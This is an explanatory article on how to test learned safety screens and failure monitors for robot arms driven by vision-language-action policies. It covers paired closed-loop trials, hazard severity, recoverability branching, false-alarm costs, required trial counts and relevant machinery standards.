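A screen with low error rates on recorded chunks may not reduce accidents, because each rejection on a running robot changes what happens next. The arm waits, retreats or follows a different chunk, and any of these may prevent an accident, postpone it or cause another. Measuring the net effect requires a closed-loop test that counts hazards with the screen on and off.

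### A test protocol

1. **Fix the versions.** Freeze the policy, the screen, the threshold and the response to a rejection before the first trial.
2. **Define the hazards in advance.** Write down which events count and how the simulator or an observer will recognise them.
3. **Pair the trials.** Run the policy with and without the screen from the same initial states, using the same random seeds.
4. **Record two results per trial:** whether a hazard occurred, and whether the robot completed the task.
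5. **Add a random control** that interferes with the policy as often as the screen does but ignores the score.
6. **Test unseen tasks** and report them separately from the tasks in the screen's training data.
7. **Give counts and intervals** along with the percentages.

Pairing runs by initial state removes some of the luck from the comparison. Without it, a screen could look good because fewer of its trials began with a cup at the edge of the table. *Successful but Unsafe* compares paired runs with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose 20 initial states lead to a hazard only without the screen and 5 only with it. If the screen had no effect, the hazard in each of these 25 pairs would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

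The right random control depends on what the screen does after rejecting a chunk. If it draws new chunks, as Pre-VLA does, the control should choose at random among the same number of candidates, as in the tests of HDH. If it makes the robot retreat or stop, the control should reject chunks at random at the same rate, because a robot that spends much of its time retreating has fewer accidents whether or not the screen rejects the right chunks.

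### Why hazards need their own count

A policy that succeeds at more tasks is not necessarily safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* checks recorded episodes against limits on contact force, joint torque, the tilt and slip of held objects, and the movement of objects that the robot should leave alone. Fifteen of its LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet they broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but a smaller share of its episodes were safe (72.0% against 77.4%).

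Unsafe episodes should be counted across all trials, including failures. Of the 18 LIBERO policies, OpenVLA had the smallest share of episodes that were successful but unsafe, at 10.8%, partly because many of its unsafe episodes also failed. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is successful episodes or all episodes. *SafeStage* found violations in 70.84% of successful episodes, and these unsafe successes made up 23.90% of all episodes.

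A plain count also treats a light knock and a hard impact alike. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore scores the severity of each violation as

severity = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit)).

The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and any of 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation. This would show if a screen made hard impacts lighter without reducing the number of impacts.

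The method of detecting hazards also needs checking. The navigation tests in *Successful but Unsafe* count a contact whenever the simulator moves the agent a shorter distance than commanded. A second check, which only infers contact, misses these contacts if the agent still slides along the obstacle. The paper therefore also reports how many episodes with contact the second check classifies as contact-free.

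### Pre-VLA: more successes, but no hazard count

Sun and colleagues tested Pre-VLA with the policy RynnVLA-002 in 10,000 episodes on each of four LIBERO suites. The last column of the table gives the success rates that Cen, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *RynnVLA-002* for the version of the policy that outputs discrete tokens. Their other version, which outputs continuous commands, averaged 97.4%.

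| Suite | Policy alone | With Pre-VLA | Policy alone, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 10.29% | 19.61% | 87.6% |
| Goal | 72.25% | 81.26% | 94.6% |
| Object | 1.14% | 3.95% | 96.8% |
| Spatial | 39.48% | 45.66% | 94.2% |
| Average | 30.79% | 37.62% | 93.3% |

Pre-VLA raised the success rate on every suite, while the random control stayed close to the policy's own rate. With this many episodes, the average gain of 6.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

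The baseline's low success rate is much harder to explain. On LIBERO-Object, the policy succeeded in about 1.1% of episodes, whereas Cen and colleagues had measured 96.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rates to earlier cleaning of the policy's training data. But Cen and colleagues also cleaned theirs, by removing failed demonstrations and commands that did nothing, so cleaning in itself cannot be the cause. Either the two teams cleaned the data differently or something else went wrong.

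Chunk length does not explain the gap either. Pre-VLA's tests used chunks of five commands. Cen and colleagues used chunks of ten for LIBERO-10 and Spatial but five for Goal and Object, and the largest drop is on Object, where the chunk lengths match.

A policy that nearly always fails proposes many poor chunks, so a screen has many opportunities to improve results. To test a stronger baseline, Sun and colleagues picked six tasks that the policy already performed well, and success rose from 86.51% to 90.72%. With 250 episodes per task and method, this gain would be about 3.6 standard errors. However, 250 episodes would make each task's gain a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, and none of the six reported gains is, so the actual number of episodes is uncertain. This test also had no random control.

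The evidence for Pre-VLA so far concerns task success rather than safety, because neither experiment reports how often the robot collided with something or dropped an object. The simulator could probably have supplied these counts, since Pre-VLA's labelling formula already uses a flag for collisions and drops. More successes may well have meant fewer drops, but the results of *SafeVLA-Bench* show why this needs measuring.

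### WAtcher: fewer hazards at the same rejection rate

Shan and colleagues counted hazards and successes separately. They tested WAtcher in new scenes of four training tasks: ranking blocks by size, passing an object between two arms, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. Every monitor and the random control rejected the same share of chunks as Safe-Guard, while a perfect detector rejected exactly the hazardous ones. Adding up the results from clean and randomised scenes gives:

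| Check | Hazardous trials, of 160 | Successful trials, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (24%) | 132 (83%) |
| Random rejection | 35 (22%) | 130 (81%) |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 21 (13%) | 135 (84%) |
| Safe-Guard | 13 (8%) | 137 (86%) |
| Perfect detector | 5 (3%) | 140 (88%) |

Random rejection reduced the number of hazardous trials by only 4, while Safe-Guard reduced it by 26. Most of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore comes from rejecting the right chunks rather than from making the robot retreat more often.

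A larger run with 400 paired trials gave similar results. The share of hazardous trials fell from 27.0% to 10.8% with Safe-Guard and to 15.3% with the ContactGuard-style monitor. On four unseen tasks, also with 400 paired trials, it fell from 29.8% to 17.3% with Safe-Guard and to 21.0% with the ContactGuard-style monitor. Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials by about 60% on training tasks but only 42% on unseen ones, which is consistent with its lower offline accuracy on unseen tasks.

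Chance cannot plausibly explain the improvement over the policy alone. The reduction from 108 to 43 hazardous trials would be significant under McNemar's test even in the least favourable case, where no initial state led to a hazard under both conditions. The comparison with the ContactGuard-style monitor, 43 hazardous trials against 61, is less certain. The difference would be highly significant if all 43 started from initial states that also led to a hazard with the monitor, but if none did, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

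A retrained Safe-Guard also reduced the share of hazardous trials for another world-action model, Fast-WAM-Joint, from 25.8% to 11.3%.

These simulated tests probably miss the same kinds of accidents as the training data. If the simulator counts hazards by the same event rules used to label Safe-Guard's training windows, accidents outside those rules are missing from both. The four tasks also did not include the knives and sharp objects that make up the semantic dangers.

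### What a geometric check can and cannot replace

A learned screen should be compared with an ordinary collision check, because the ordinary check needs no hazard data. Shan and colleagues used a conventional check based on the exact shapes and positions of objects, and added joint limits and a boundary at the table.

In the 400 trials on training tasks, the geometric check reduced hazardous contacts from 52 to 11, but losses of support (slips and drops) only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced losses of support to 25. Since 52 and 56 add up to the policy's 108 hazardous trials without screening, each hazardous trial seems to be counted in only one category. If so, 18 of the 43 hazardous trials that remained with Safe-Guard were contacts, so it was somewhat worse than the geometric check at preventing contacts but much better at preventing losses of support.

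Using both checks seems sensible. If a combined system did as well as the better check in each category, 36 hazardous trials, or 9%, would remain. Nobody has tested this estimate, and the combination would reject more chunks than either check alone.

### Staged hazards on a real arm

Shan and colleagues staged three dangerous scenarios with the UR7e arm, using 20 paired layouts for each. Two observers counted hazards from video without knowing which method was running, so these counts depend less on the training labels than the counts from simulation do.

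The policy alone caused hazards in 43 of 60 runs, and Safe-Guard reduced this to 6. A depth-camera collision check left 19 hazardous runs, Safe-Guard without imagined frames left 13, and an adapted ContactGuard-style monitor left 11.

Safe-Guard had six hazards in 60 runs, a rate of 10% with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%. For the policy alone, the interval is 59% to 82%, so the improvement is clear. Safe-Guard's lead over the ContactGuard-style monitor is uncertain, because even if all six of Safe-Guard's hazards occurred in layouts where the other monitor also failed, a difference of five runs would give a *p*-value of 0.06.

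The designers chose these layouts because they were dangerous, so the 10% figure does not estimate how often the robot would cause harm in ordinary use. In 60 control runs without obstacles, Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms, a rate of 5% (interval 2% to 14%).

On five other real-robot tasks, the robot succeeded in 148 of 200 trials (74.0%) with Safe-Guard and 151 of 200 (75.5%) without it. If the trials are independent, these results are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7, which rules out a large loss of success but not a moderate one.

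### RESCUE: trying both responses from the same moment

A paired test compares whole episodes, so it does not show whether a particular alarm helped. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to the moment of the alarm. The method evaluates monitors of ongoing episodes, but it can also evaluate screens.

During a normal simulated episode, RESCUE saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. It later restores each saved state and runs two sets of branches from it. In one set, the policy continues. In the other, the robot first follows a fixed script. It freezes, then lowers and releases an object if the last gripper command calls for this, retracts the arm and hands control back to the policy.

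Small random changes to the arm commands make the branches differ. RESCUE starts with four branches per response and adds as many as twelve more when the result is close. The study covered 1,562 episodes, 262 of them failures, and 128,340 branches.

The method only works if a restored state behaves exactly like the original. The researchers replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the recorded joint movements every time. But a stricter test showed that the camera noise the policy received did not match, so they fixed the mismatch and reran the affected branches.

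The value of a saved state *s* is the success probability of the best available response:

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Pr(success in the time left | *s*, *a*).

A state counts as recoverable if *V* is at least 0.5. Using only a few branches gives a rough estimate of the probability, so RESCUE deliberately uses a low estimate. An episode's recoverability horizon is its last recoverable state.

Suppose a cup has rolled behind a box. If continuing succeeds 10% of the time and backing away first succeeds 60% of the time, *V* is 0.6 and the state is recoverable. The same state is unrecoverable if the robot has no script for backing away.

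This difference was large for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. Of 66 failed episodes, only 14 contained a recoverable state when the only option was to let the policy continue, compared with 34 when the script was also available. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm could not have made success likely with either response.

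The script did not always help. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy by adding strong noise to its commands, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state under continuation, compared with 41 with the script.

The same method could test a safety screen by measuring hazards instead of task success. At every rejection, an engineer would save the simulated state, then execute the rejected chunk in one copy and the retreat in another. Comparing the two outcomes would show which rejections prevented an accident, which made no difference, and which led to a retreat that caused an accident.

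### The break-even false-alarm rate

Whether the robot should intervene depends on more than whether the task can still succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues penalize the time and resets needed to complete a task when an alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. The penalty is 1 per reset, and they scale the time penalty so that a typical successful episode incurs 0.1.

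Their formula gives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still no more expensive than never intervening:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*T*<sub>fail</sub> − *T*<sub>alarm</sub>) / (Δ + *C*<sub>never</sub>).

Here *p* is the share of episodes that fail, *d* the share of failures that raise an alarm and *c* the cost per step. *T*<sub>fail</sub> is the length of a failed episode, and *T*<sub>alarm</sub> the average time of the alarm. The denominator is the extra cost of a false alarm. Its first part, Δ, is one reset minus the time the interrupted episode would still have needed. *C*<sub>never</sub> is the cost of completing the task from a new start.

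One simple monitor raises an alarm when the gripper has stopped making progress. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of episodes failed, so there were 0.159 failures for every success. The monitor detected 87.9% of them, on average 87 steps before the time limit, which saved 0.090 resets each. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets. The result is

*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24 = 1.0%.

The researchers chose the threshold on separate data to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. The monitor added 0.084 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.139.

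A better detector would do little to change this. Even one that recognised every failure at the first step would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on which successful episodes it interrupted. A failed episode ends in a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only time, equivalent to at most 0.23 resets per failure. One false alarm cancels the savings from more than five correctly detected failures.

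These limits apply to whole episodes and to a response that discards the attempt. After a false rejection, Pre-VLA draws another sample and WAtcher makes a short retreat, so both can tolerate more false rejections. When the researchers replaced the reset with the recovery script, the extra penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on the two main combinations of policy and benchmark, no monitor had a demonstrably lower penalty than never intervening.

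### Good detection scores, poor decisions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five real monitors on up to four test sets each, giving 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Five common measures of detection and timing, three of them versions of AUROC, favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases. But none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening when measured by the cost of completing the task.

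Episode length is again part of the explanation. All the failures were timeouts at 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps reached an AUROC of 100%. When the researchers limited the comparison to early parts of the episodes, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 97.9% to 63.7%.

In *RESCUE*, five of the 15 combinations beat random alarms raised at the same rate, but a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor also did so on all four test sets. A screen should therefore beat both random alarms and the unscreened policy, as Safe-Guard did in its simulated tests.

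A similar gap appears in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), a study of OpenVLA's internal activations. Covering part of the camera image lowered success from 57 to 17 of 100 episodes. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to recognise the steps before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 97.2%. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered images, the probe still issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those images.

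Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy also failed often with a clear view. But a robot that stopped at every warning would rarely work without interruption. The AUROC is probably inflated too, because the probe's training and test episodes shared the same tasks, initial states and random seed.

Monitoring can still help when failures are common. A SAFE-style monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests on the weakened policies, and its largest reduction came in a setting where 34% of episodes failed.

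### Why the cost model does not price injury

RESCUE assigns penalties to resets and to the robot's time. In its simulated episodes, a failure wastes at most 220 steps and causes no breakage or injury. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties leave out damage on real hardware, and that they chose the values instead of measuring them in use.

To include damage to objects, suppose that each failure causes damage equivalent to *D* resets on average and that an alarm prevents this damage. The saving per detected failure then rises by *D*, and *C*<sub>never</sub> rises by 0.159*D* because the unscreened robot also causes damage when it fails. For the progress monitor above, the break-even rate reaches the actual 7.25% when *D* is about 0.6.

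If one failure in 100 breaks something, the monitor would therefore be worth using when each breakage costs at least as much as 60 resets. This assumes that the alarm comes before the damage, but alarms that come at step 133 on average would often be too late.

It is better to set a separate upper limit on the probability of injury, then use costs to choose among the systems that meet it. If injuries were counted as a cost too, enough saved time could make up for a broken hand.

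### How many trials a low-risk claim needs

A short series of trials without a hazard is weak evidence that the robot is safe. If the true hazard rate per trial is *r*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a hazard is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* requires this chance to be at most 5%, which takes roughly 3/*r* trials without a hazard.

| Claimed hazard rate | Hazard-free trials needed | Time at one trial per minute |
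|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| Below 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| Below 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 hours |

Even if Safe-Guard had prevented every hazard in its 60 staged runs, the true hazard rate could still have been as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 trials if no hazards occur and 473 if one does. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, since a robot that performs 500 tasks a day would cause a hazard every two days on average.

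Showing that one screen is better than another also takes many trials. If the true hazard rates matched the measured rates of 10.8% for Safe-Guard and 15.3% for the ContactGuard-style monitor, an unpaired test would need about 870 trials per screen for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing trials by layout lowers this number if the same layouts tend to be dangerous for both screens.

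Repeating similar trials gives less information than these figures imply, because a thousand trials with one cup on one table reveal little about how the robot handles other cups. LIBERO-Plus, for example, contains many variants of ten basic tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single episodes, their interval ran from 0.023 to 0.279, more than twice as wide as before.

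The claim also covers only the tested version under the test conditions. If the policy, the screen or the threshold changes, the count has to start again.

### Robot standards and machinery law

Tests like these do not certify a robot as safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* bases its force limit of 200 newtons on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work close to people. It describes the limit as a stand-in for simulation, not as a threshold for certifying hardware. Its simulated scenes also contain no people.

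Industrial safety standards also cover control system reliability. ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels for safety-related machinery control systems by their average frequency of dangerous failures. Level d, the default for industrial robots in the 2011 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition, which replaced it, sets out the requirements for safety functions in more detail.

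Showing such a rate by hazard-free operation alone would take about three million hours, or 340 years. Engineers instead rely on proven components, redundancy and automatic fault detection. These methods deal well with a broken sensor or a crashed computer, but they do not show that a correctly running network will recognise a slipping cup. In closed-loop trials with no hardware faults, Safe-Guard accepted 18% of the hazardous chunks.

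The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" and based on machine learning. It also requires such systems to keep the machine within its defined task and space, and manufacturers to make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions. It is open to interpretation whether "self-evolving" covers a network that, like Safe-Guard, stops learning before it is sold.

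The published tests of Pre-VLA and WAtcher measure task success and, for WAtcher, hazards. They are not conformity assessments, so they do not establish that either screen meets these requirements. For now, a cautious design would base its safety case on certified functions such as speed limits, protective stops and separation from people, and use the learned screen to prevent accidents that those functions miss. If a manufacturer relies on the screen to justify running the arm faster or leaving out a fence, the screen becomes a safety function and needs the proof required of one.
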